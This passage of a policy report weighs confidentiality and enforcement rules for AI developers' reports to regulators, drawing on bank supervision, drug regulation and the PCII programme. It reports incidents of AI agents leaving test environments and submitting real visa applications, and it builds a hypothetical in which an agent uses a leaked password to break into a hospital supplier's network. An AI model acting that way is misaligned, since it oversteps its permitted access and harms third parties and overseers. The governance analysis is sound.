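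The very largest developers would face assessments by licensed auditors at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to respond to a finding, and the auditor would then have seven days to give its opinion on the response. This resembles the exchange between a bank and its examiners, except that the examiner is a private firm. PolicyRisk says the auditors would have broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they had assessed, with an exception for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. It doesn't mention a specific penalty for an auditor that leaks a developer's secrets.

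The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours in the bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post adds that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, would count even if the thief had not yet used them.

A developer whose model weights have just been stolen may know very little after three days. It might blame a contractor's password, then discover a week later that the intruder got in another way. PolicyRisk says companies could amend their submissions, which should make them more willing to send an early guess. However, its summary mentions no rule against using the original version as evidence in an enforcement case.

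The FRONTIER Act provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. The bill looks more like bank supervision than like the PCII programme, because it would keep some information from the public while leaving the government free to act on it.

One cosponsor, Erin Houchin, argued for the bill by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". With a confidential reporting channel, the government would learn about such an incident, but the public would learn of it only if the developer or an official disclosed it.

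The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Quarterly reports on the automation of research

Neither of Obernolte's summaries describes regular reporting of figures on how far a developer has automated its research. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had proposed a system for collecting such figures. ARI's proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would apply to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

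ARI's reporting timetable is based on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which receives reports from public companies every quarter and shortly after certain major events. Under ARI, AI developers would file quarterly figures on research automation, and a separate report within four business days of discovering a material change. The commission publishes most company filings for investors, but ARI would keep developers' filings confidential.

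The main figure would be the share of computing power that a developer devotes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. ARI prefers this to an estimate of the researcher hours that AI systems have replaced, because an outsider can audit computing records more easily than a company's guess. Developers could still supply the estimate as a supplement.

Suppose a developer's AI systems use 20% of the computing power for its experiments in March and 60% in April. If the regulator's rules counted that change as material, the company would have to report it without waiting for the end of the quarter. It would also have to report what share of the systems' output people had checked. If that share had fallen from half to a tenth, officials would learn that human oversight had weakened as the work sped up.

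ARI also lists conditions for meaningful oversight. People must be able to intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research process, and they must have enough information to judge whether the system is safe. The output must arrive slowly enough for them to check each action properly. Review procedures must leave people in material control of decisions that the systems would otherwise make alone.

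The blueprint says FOIA exemptions would protect trade secrets and proprietary information in the filings, but it doesn't say whether Congress should write a new exemption or rely on Exemption 4. Exemption 4 would probably cover an automation figure that a company keeps private.

ARI would also require public summaries for one category of disclosures (safety, evaluation and oversight), because these are more useful to the public and less commercially sensitive. The government would combine the other figures in an annual report, although with so few companies, each could infer much about the others' figures from the totals.

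No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, or for its own mistakes if it corrected them in good faith. Penalties would apply to knowingly false statements and to failures to keep the required records.

The word "alone" leaves the government considerable freedom. Under ARI's proposal, it could use findings from the filings to tighten a developer's reporting duties or as evidence of whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. If a developer had promised in its framework to stop an experiment when automation passed a certain level, and a filing showed that it had carried on, the regulator could punish it for that. PCII submitters have firmer protection, because another regulator can't use their submissions for enforcement without their consent.

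Under ARI's proposal, a standing oversight team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices. If a filing raised doubts, the regulator could check the figures by inspecting the developer's internal records or sending an accredited private examiner with secure access to them. A developer would find it harder to report a falsely reassuring number if it expected someone to look at the computing logs behind it.

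ARI would rotate the examiners and restrict their movement between the regulator, private examiners and developers. These rules address the problem that the Goldman Sachs case exposed. The blueprint also calls for security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings, but does not describe the controls or specify who would compensate a developer after a leak.

The main obstacle to the blueprint is political, because Congress would have to give a regulator powers that CAISI lacks.

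### Peter Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills makes a broader argument for giving officials powers like those of bank examiners. He defines supervision as the power to obtain private information without first opening an investigation, combined with discretion over what to do with it.

Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then send its supervisors regular reports on its activities and test results. The supervisors could ask for more information, interview staff at any level, observe internal meetings and see how the developer used AI tools in its own work.

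Wills argues that supervision suits AI because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. If Congress wrote a safety test into law, the test might become outdated before officials could change it. Supervisors could start by collecting information and offering informal advice, then delay a release or require changes if they found a serious danger. They might treat a company more leniently if it had been open with them, which gives companies a reason to be candid despite the supervisors' power over them.

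The same discretion creates the main risks. Wills warns that supervisors could make arbitrary or biased decisions, or use their powers so vigorously that they block useful innovations. They could also become too deferential to companies that know more than they do and can offer them much higher salaries. Their remit might gradually spread to less serious matters, increasing the burden on developers and distracting supervisors from the largest dangers.

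Secrecy would make capture harder to detect. If a supervisor let a developer ignore a warning for a year, outsiders would not know about the warning or the lack of a response, just as investors in Silicon Valley Bank did not know how many findings the bank had left unresolved. Wills's case would therefore be stronger if it included a duty to publish some findings after a fixed period, or an inspector who could review the files without the supervisor's permission.

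He also recognises that access to companies' information would make supervisors a target for hackers, and he calls for strong defences against attacks and accidental leaks. His post proposes no specific rules on FOIA requests, lawsuits or sharing with other agencies. A developer would need such rules to know what it was risking by letting a supervisor into its meetings.

For example, one benefit he suggests is that supervisors could spread good safety practices from one developer to another. A supervisor who learns of one company's better way to detect dangerous requests might help every other company by describing it. But the first company may consider the method a trade secret, and rivals could copy it at once. Supervisors could ask permission first, or describe the general idea without the details, but either approach needs a rule that defines what belongs to the company.

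### California's exemption for incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires some of this information. It is a disclosure law rather than a licensing system. Developers must write and publish their own safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

As enacted in 2025, SB 53 exempts these incident reports from the California Public Records Act, along with certain reports from employees and the summaries that large developers send the office about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This is simpler than Exemption 4 because the office can refuse a request without first deciding whether a report contains confidential commercial information.

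Despite the exemption, the Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A federal agency that received a copy would have to apply FOIA to it, since a state law can't exempt federal records.

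SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the exemption does not stop California's attorney general, who enforces the act, from using a report in a case against the developer. The act therefore clearly restricts public access to the reports but only weakly restricts how the government can use them.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which should give the public an overall picture. Anonymity may be hard to preserve when the press has already reported some of the incidents.

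*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how California should carry out the law. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that the state must still ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and must prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Exempting information from disclosure may remove one reason to withhold it from officials, but evidently doesn't ensure that they receive everything they need.

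They also consider how to sort incident reports an early choice that will affect how the state manages risks for years. Confidentiality rules don't help an office decide which of a hundred reports to read first. Some of the review's contributors have since joined AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although its recommendations would increase those companies' duties.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so a developer may soon have to explain the same incident to several governments under different confidentiality rules. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That could reduce the number of copies of each incident report, although existing state laws might lead to disputes over which duties count as new.

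### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The President could extend some protection without waiting for Congress. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* calls on him to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and communications. The government would then name a lead agency for the sector, decide which companies belong to it and set up ways for them to share information about threats.

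ARI applies a test that CISA developed for choosing new sectors. A sector must provide common functions to the economy, government or society, and its disruption must be able to seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Existing arrangements must also be inadequate, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

One argument that AI could cause serious harm is that hospitals, banks and government departments increasingly rely on models from a few developers, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything that other companies have built on it. ARI adds that attackers can poison a model's training data or copy its abilities by questioning it repeatedly, which ordinary software rules were not written to prevent.

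The group defines the sector broadly, to include data centres, makers of specialised chips, model weights and the systems developers use for evaluation. If the President accepted this definition, a report that intruders had found a way to copy a developer's weights would have a stronger claim to PCII protection. So would a report that someone had corrupted the software a developer uses to test its models.

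A designation would do the most to protect reports about attacks on developers. It would do little to protect information about a new training method or a quarterly figure on automated research, and it would not extend the 2002 act to CAISI.

The designation might also become harder to justify if Congress passed another proposal, such as the FRONTIER Act. Opponents could then argue that the sector already had adequate oversight and therefore failed one part of CISA's test.

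### The Clayton task force and the next Congress

On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force will consult AI companies, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to send the President its recommendations.

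MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that Clayton has made incident reporting a priority and is considering making it mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The government told the company to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent it from happening again.

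He wants the dialogue between companies and the government to be "candid and comprehensive", but he also wants the public to see the government as a "cop on the beat". Bank supervisors combine these roles, helped by legal powers and a relationship that lasts for years. The task force has neither, so developers will probably want to know before they speak whether an admission could lead to an investigation.

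The group's membership makes that question more pressing. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can bring cases against companies that deceive consumers, and a senior Pentagon official. A developer that described an incident to the whole group would be telling both an enforcement agency and a potential customer. Clayton's public remarks covered the timing and completeness of reports, but not any limit on how the reports could be used.

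Members of Congress have introduced more proposals but have not settled the matter. In October, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill, which would have independent evaluators work under the Commerce Department.

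Anthropic's draft would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, only the Commerce Department could go to court over such a threat. This would limit which officials could act on an evaluator's findings, and so would partly serve as a use restriction. The draft would also limit the government's ability to respond to smaller dangers, which is part of why it has drawn criticism.

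The November elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin sees signs that a few measures, including a duty to report incidents to Congress, could attract veto-proof majorities.

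Reports to Congress would raise confidentiality questions that none of the three older models covers. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress's own records, so a journalist could not use it to obtain a report from a committee. But a member could read the report aloud on the floor of the House without risking a lawsuit or prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members say in debate. A developer might accept that risk for a short account of an incident, but it would be much less willing to include the attack code or the details of a safeguard it had not yet repaired.

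## Which features would suit frontier AI evaluation

A single file from an AI developer can contain several kinds of secret, and the rules for infrastructure, banks and drugs would treat each kind differently. The following file is invented. Larch, a fictional developer that uses an unreleased model inside the company, sends CAISI four documents:

- a quarterly figure showing that AI systems led 26% of Larch's research experiments, up from 15%;
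- the result of a failed safeguard test, in which a filter let through 12 of 100 requests for help with attacking water-pump software;
- a description of a training method that cuts the computing power Larch needs by a third;
- a report on an agent that left its test environment and used a leaked password to enter a hospital supplier's network.

Most of this file would fall outside all three systems today, so the table assumes that Congress has copied each system's rules into AI law and made all four documents eligible. The drug rules are the FDA's, except where the table mentions the EMA.

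| Document | Rules | Who could see it | Who could act on it | When the public would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation figure | PCII | Trained officials and contractors who need it for security work | Security officials; other regulators only with Larch's consent | No set date |
| Automation figure | Bank supervision | The supervisor and agencies it shares with | The supervisor and those agencies | Probably never, unless it led to a formal order |
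| Automation figure | Drug regulation | The regulator's staff | The regulator | Only as part of an industry total |
| Failed safeguard test | PCII | Trained officials and contractors who need it for security work | Security officials, who could also warn other companies | Possibly at once, in a warning that hid Larch's name |
| Failed safeguard test | Bank supervision | The supervisor and agencies it shares with | The supervisor, which could order a repair | If a formal order described it |
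| Failed safeguard test | Drug regulation | The regulator's staff, and perhaps outside advisers | The regulator, which could refuse approval | In summary within weeks of US approval; in full about four months after EMA's opinion |
| Training method | PCII | Trained officials and contractors who need it for security work | Security officials, if it had a bearing on a threat | No set date |
| Training method | Bank supervision | The supervisor and agencies it shares with | The supervisor and those agencies | Never, unless Larch published its own copy |
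| Training method | Drug regulation | The regulator's department, and courts in some cases | The regulator | Never, as long as it stayed secret |
| Incident report | PCII | Trained officials and contractors, and Congress | Security officials and criminal prosecutors, but not the supplier's lawyers directly | Possibly at once, in a warning that hid Larch's name |
| Incident report | Bank supervision | The supervisor, agencies it shares with, and perhaps a litigant | The supervisor, those agencies and perhaps the litigant | If a formal order or a trial revealed it |
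| Incident report | Drug regulation | The regulator's staff | The regulator | After approval, without victims' names |

Larch would probably choose the PCII rules for its incident report, because they restrict enforcement most. The drug rules suit the training method, which few outsiders need to read. But if Larch never asked for approval to sell the model, the same rules could keep the failed safeguard test secret indefinitely. An institute would do better to treat the four documents separately.

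*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests sorting information by who needs it. Only governments would receive details of training methods and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results and reports of incidents, including near misses. The paper concedes that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model behave as its developer intends may be both a safeguard and a valuable training method. Larch would have an incentive to classify a document about such a technique as a training method, so the institute should make the final choice after hearing Larch's reasons.

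### Protection on receipt and a specific exemption

Protection on receipt works in the PCII programme because a slow decision does the submitter little harm. AI developers need this protection even more when they report incidents. Larch's engineers can't wait for lawyers to negotiate terms while an agent is still inside another company's network.

However, CAISI should not copy the submitter's right to have a rejected document returned or destroyed. That right is reasonable for the training method, but if Larch could withdraw the incident report, CAISI could lose its only record that Larch's agent entered the network.

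Someone would also have to check what companies had marked as secret, and CAISI's annual budget is only $15 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. A small staff could take years to do this, leaving documents provisionally protected in the meantime. One remedy would be to let protection lapse after 90 days for any passage the company had not justified keeping secret.

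A specific FOIA exemption works if officials can easily recognise the records it covers, as they can with bank examination reports and could with evaluations of unreleased models. It would also settle the doubt over whether CAISI's own scores are exempt from disclosure.

Incident reports are harder to define. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October 2026. The guidance defines an *SI control incident* (SI means super intelligence) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It treats an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into taking it.

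That definition would be a poor boundary for legal protection. Larch may not know on the first day whether its agent acted uninstructed or followed a command hidden on a web page. Officials may also disagree with Larch about the cause. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that logs from recent incidents showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An exemption should therefore cover any report of what a developer reasonably believes is an incident or near miss, whatever investigators later conclude.

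The exemption should not cover basic facts about the institute's own work, such as how many reports it has received and how many warnings remain unresolved. An industry-wide count of unresolved warnings would reveal almost nothing about how any developer trains its models.

### Lawyers' advice

Preserved privilege is probably the easiest feature to copy, because both banks and PCII submitters already have it. With it, Larch could show CAISI its lawyers' analysis of the break-in and still withhold that analysis from the hospital supplier if the supplier sued.

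Developers might run every investigation through their lawyers to keep the results out of court, but they can already do that without the clause, which would only remove a penalty for telling the institute more. Privilege also does not hide the underlying facts, so the supplier could still question Larch's engineers about what the agent did and ask for the computer logs.

### Who owns the findings and who may discuss them

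Bank supervisors can claim to own their findings because banks cannot opt out of supervision. Larch can stop cooperating with CAISI, and might well do so if it had to give up control of everything CAISI learned from its model. But if Larch owned all the results, CAISI couldn't correct a system card that described the failed safeguard test as a success.

A testing agreement could specify that Larch owns the model and the documents it supplied, and that CAISI owns its test questions and conclusions. Larch could use the conclusions to repair its filter, and CAISI could use them to compare models and advise other officials.

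Larch should also be free to discuss most of the results. Banks must keep their supervisory ratings confidential partly because disclosure could cause bank runs, a risk that does not apply to AI developers.

CAISI would still need some narrower limits on disclosure. Developers should keep CAISI's test questions secret, since another company could train a model to answer them. If a test uncovered a flaw in someone else's software, Larch should say nothing about it publicly until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

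A different rule could deal with selective advertising. If Larch quoted a favourable result from a CAISI test, CAISI would be allowed to publish the test's other results, leaving out dangerous details. Larch could avoid publication by not citing CAISI.

### Limits on rivals' use

Data exclusivity depends on the FDA's control over which drugs can be sold. No American agency has that control over AI models, so Larch would have to protect its training method through secrecy.

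Kolt and colleagues propose a more practical limit, which they call reciprocity. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. This limits who gets the information but not how they use it, so it doesn't need a licensing system. A rival that had reported its own failed safeguards could learn about Larch's failure and check its own filter for the same weakness.

Reciprocity would not make participants trustworthy, because a company might submit a trivial report to gain access, or an employee might leak what the company received. The institute could require reports of a minimum quality and exclude companies that broke the rules, but exclusion would make it harder to warn those companies. In an emergency, officials should warn every company at risk, whether or not it had contributed.

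### The FTC inquiry and onward sharing

Before Larch sent its incident report, its lawyers would want to know which other agencies might obtain it. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers illustrates why. The commission opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, Infobae reported. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By early November it had not brought a case against either company.

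In October the White House task force, which includes Ferguson, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, this came after Anthropic itself reported that its agents had sent visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load, and it found the real one on a live government website.

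The inquiry had begun months earlier, so this sequence does not prove that the FTC used Anthropic's report against the company. But if an enforcement agency demands incident documents soon after a company voluntarily reports an incident, the company's lawyer might well advise it to write less next time.

OpenAI and other companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Fear of enforcement may partly explain the delays, but some companies may simply have been slow to notice what their agents had done.

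The FTC might not need CAISI's help to get Larch's report. In 2024 the FTC ordered several companies to provide information for a study of AI investments and partnerships, including information they had given to any other government body, even a foreign one, in connection with related inquiries. A similar order could require Larch to hand over its own copy of the CAISI file. A rule that bound only CAISI would therefore leave a large gap in confidentiality.

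Congress could close the gap by barring other agencies from demanding a developer's submissions to the institute, while letting them demand the underlying records. The FTC could still demand the agent's logs from Larch, but not the report in which Larch's engineers had picked out the most damaging entries and guessed at the cause.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse incidents. A use restriction would need to cover outside evaluators too, because they may hold the same secrets as CAISI. More evaluators will soon hold such secrets, because companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

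Officials could also share reports with other governments. In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Delo. Larch might accept that China should hear about an agent attacking hospitals, but it would not want the message to include its name or its security arrangements. Officials could normally describe the danger without including either.

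If Larch had told hospitals that its agents could not leave the test environment when it knew they could, an enforcement agency such as the FTC should be able to act. A confidentiality rule that prevented this would protect companies that deceive others as well as those that are candid.

### A promise not to act

Suppose Larch reports that the agent may still have working passwords for the hospital supplier, and that Larch plans to keep the agent running while it investigates. If CAISI has promised to use the report only for research, it will know about the danger but be unable to stop it. If CAISI has made no promise, Larch's lawyers may remove the passage about the passwords before CAISI sees it.

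Suppose that without such a promise, developers report four out of every ten serious incidents, and officials can deal with three of those four. If developers report eight with the promise, officials would have to deal with at least three of the eight to do as well as before. A promise that doubles the number of reports is therefore worthwhile only if officials remain more than half as effective at dealing with each one.

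The calculation overstates the benefit of the promise because it assumes that the number of incidents stays the same. A developer that expects no penalty may take fewer precautions. Nobody knows the real reporting rates for AI, and the PCII programme provides too little evidence to show that limits on use would double them.

How effective officials can still be depends on what the promise forbids. Somebody needs to change the passwords, warn the supplier and stop Larch's agent, but none of these steps requires a fine. A rule could therefore allow *protective use* (acting to prevent or limit harm) while restricting *punitive use* (penalising the company for what it has done).

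The distinction is not perfectly clear. An order from officials to stop using its best research model for three months could cost Larch far more than a fine. The order would still be protective if it lasted only as long as the danger and Larch could quickly challenge it before a judge.

CAISI also has no power to give such an order. It would have to pass the report to an agency that did, and the limits would have to bind that agency too. Otherwise the agency could soon use an emergency report for enforcement.

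### Testing the compromises

One possible compromise would keep reports out of private lawsuits but let officials act in an emergency. The hospital supplier could not use Larch's report as evidence, but it could still obtain the logs and question the engineers. This would protect Larch's candour, but the supplier would have to reconstruct facts that Larch had already explained to the government.

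The compromise would not remove the threat that developers probably fear most at the moment, which is legal action by government enforcers. A ban on private use would still let the FTC and state attorneys general use a report, unless the law covered them as well. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, as Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

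An exception for emergencies also does little about dangers that develop slowly. If the share of Larch's research led by AI rose from 26% to 70% in two quarters, nobody would be in immediate danger, but officials would have good reason to ask who was checking the work. The institute would need the right to ask further questions and inspect records before an emergency arose, so Congress would have to give it some of a bank supervisor's powers.

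ARI's rule that truthful disclosure alone should bring no penalty suits the automation figure better than the incident report. No law forbids Larch from automating 26% of its research, so the rule would reassure Larch that an honest answer would not become an offence. The rule would not help much with the incident report, because the conduct Larch describes may itself be illegal.

For incidents, the promise has to protect developers from penalties for some of the conduct they report. Congress could waive civil penalties if the developer reported promptly, told the truth and repaired the damage. The waiver would not cover deliberate harm, false statements or failure to fix a problem the developer had already reported. A company that let the same kind of agent escape three times should still face some penalty, even if it reported each escape.

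In American aviation, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. Having one body receive reports and another enforce the rules would suit AI too. Removing names would help much less, because one of a few frontier developers is easier to identify than one of thousands of pilots.

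The White House task force has begun to consider a promise of this kind. On 12 November its members urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. A month earlier, task force head Jay Clayton had taken a harder line on AI products that hack websites, saying "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk.

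It isn't clear who would get liability relief. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's account also concerns critical infrastructure providers that report attacks and weaknesses. On that reading, the hospital supplier would get relief, but Larch, whose agent broke in, might not.

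The 12-month limit is also a problem because an agency might open a case in the thirteenth month over an incident that Larch reported in the eleventh. The relief would be useful only if it kept covering every report that companies made during the period. A task force's recommendation cannot guarantee this, because the agencies keep their legal powers. Even statutory protection can be temporary. The 2015 act on sharing cyber threats will expire in December unless Congress renews it, according to CNA.

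A workable arrangement would probably let officials use reports to protect people at any time, but to punish a developer only in cases it could have avoided by being honest and careful. The arrangement would work only if developers trusted it, so the terms should be in a statute and apply from the moment a report arrives. Some wrongdoing would go unpunished, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many dangers officials would otherwise never hear about. The institute should publish the number of reports it receives so that Congress can judge.

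### What an average reveals

CAISI could publish Larch's 26% as part of an industry average. Suppose Larch and four other developers report figures that average 20%. The five figures add up to 100, so Larch can subtract its own 26 and work out that the other four average 18.5%. It then knows that it is ahead of the group, but not which rival is closest. If only two developers reported and averaged 20%, Larch could subtract 26 from 40 and learn its rival's exact figure, 14%.

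Publishing an average repeatedly reveals more than publishing it once. Suppose that four developers averaged 18.5% in the spring, and that Larch joined them in the summer, when the average was 20%. If the other four developers' figures had barely changed, anyone could work out that Larch's was about 26%. A developer that publishes its own figure also weakens the protection of the others, because anyone can then subtract that figure from the total.

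Statistical agencies have long had to avoid revealing one company's data through published totals, since one factory may account for most of an industry's output in a small county. A common rule is to withhold a total if fewer than three companies contributed to it. Under this rule, an AI institute could publish an average from five developers but not from two.

Counting companies is not enough when one or two are much larger than the rest. Many agencies therefore also use the *p-percent rule*, withholding a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within a set percentage, such as 10%. The second-largest company can usually make the best estimate of the largest company's figure.

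Suppose five developers use 60, 36, 2, 1 and 1 units of computing power for autonomous research, and CAISI publishes the total of 100. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 36 and learn that the largest used no more than 64. That is within 7% of the true figure, so an agency with a 10% rule would withhold the total. If the amounts were 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, the same subtraction would give 70, which is 40% too high, so the agency could publish the total.

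An agency may also have to withhold harmless numbers. If CAISI published the total and the figures for three of the four categories of research that ARI proposes, readers could find the fourth by subtraction. CAISI would have to withhold a second figure to protect the fourth.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers publish normalised or high-level summaries instead of detailed computing figures. Larch might say that autonomous research used about twice as much of its computing power as a year ago, without giving the amount. This would protect its plans better than an exact figure, and readers could still see the trend.

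Statisticians design their confidentiality rules to hide unusual companies, but in AI the unusual company may be the one the public most needs to hear about. Five developers at 20% have the same average as one at 80% and four at 5%, but the second case is much more worrying. CAISI could publish the number of developers in broad bands, such as "one above 50%". A statistical agency would probably withhold a count of one, and rivals would try to guess which company it was. Congress would have to decide that the warning was worth the risk of identifying the company.

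American statistical agencies also promise many respondents that the government will use their answers only for statistics. That promise encourages honest reporting, but an AI institute that made the same promise could not use Larch's figure to start an inspection. Suppression rules can protect companies from one another, but an institute that adopted them would still have to decide how officials may use the data.

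### When to publish results for an unreleased model

Releasing information after a decision works for drugs because a company eventually needs a regulator's approval to sell them. Larch can use its model for research without anyone's approval and may never sell it. A company may also use a model internally for some time before announcing it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

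A model's retirement would be a poor trigger for publication because the developer controls when it happens. Larch could postpone publication for years by keeping an old model running on a minor task, much as a drug company can keep its data closed by continuing to work on an application.

A clock that starts with important internal use would be harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its *privileged tasks*, such as AI research, generating training data and testing other models. A model counts even if customers can also use it. Under a rule based on this definition, Larch's clock would start when the model began its first privileged task, whether or not Larch ever planned to release it.

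Developers update their models often, so the rule also has to specify when a new waiting period starts. Maheshwari and colleagues would require a risk report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Larch might dispute whether an update met that threshold. Charnock and colleagues avoid much of that dispute for benchmark scores by proposing that developers report them after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. CAISI could use the same dates and publish a short summary a fixed time after each report.

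The summary could describe the kinds of work the model does and how often a human expert reviews its changes to the training process. Some details should stay with officials. Maheshwari and colleagues would put information about insider threats mainly in confidential reports to regulators. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up their own research. They would share such details only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

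The delay should depend on how quickly a secret loses its value, but there is little direct evidence on this. Larch's automation figure reveals its current strategy, though competitors would learn little from it after a year, when four newer figures would exist. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that rivals learn of a new training run long before release, but that secret expires when the model comes out. It would therefore be reasonable to publish each company's automation figure after about a year and the industry bands earlier.

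CAISI could publish the result of the failed safeguard test once Larch had fixed the filter and other developers had had time to check theirs. It would also need to set a final date for publishing, since Larch might otherwise delay the repair to delay publication. If the flaw was still dangerous on that date, CAISI could report the failure without the prompts that caused it.

Publishing the training method would do little for safety, so it could stay secret for as long as Larch kept it private and competitors had not discovered it independently. CAISI should still be free to describe any risk the method created.

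The incident report, by contrast, may have little commercial value from the start. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes recent failures to faulty testing environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, publishing the cause would reveal no valuable invention to competitors and might prompt them to check their own systems. Confidentiality would mainly protect Larch from embarrassment and lawsuits. The risk of a lawsuit can last for years, so a rule that accepted it as commercial harm would keep the report confidential long after other developers needed the lesson.

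CAISI could publish a short account of the incident once the supplier's network was safe, and a fuller one within months. Larch could propose redactions and ask for more time, but publication should go ahead unless CAISI agreed in writing to delay it. Without this rule, Larch could keep the report secret by failing to reply.
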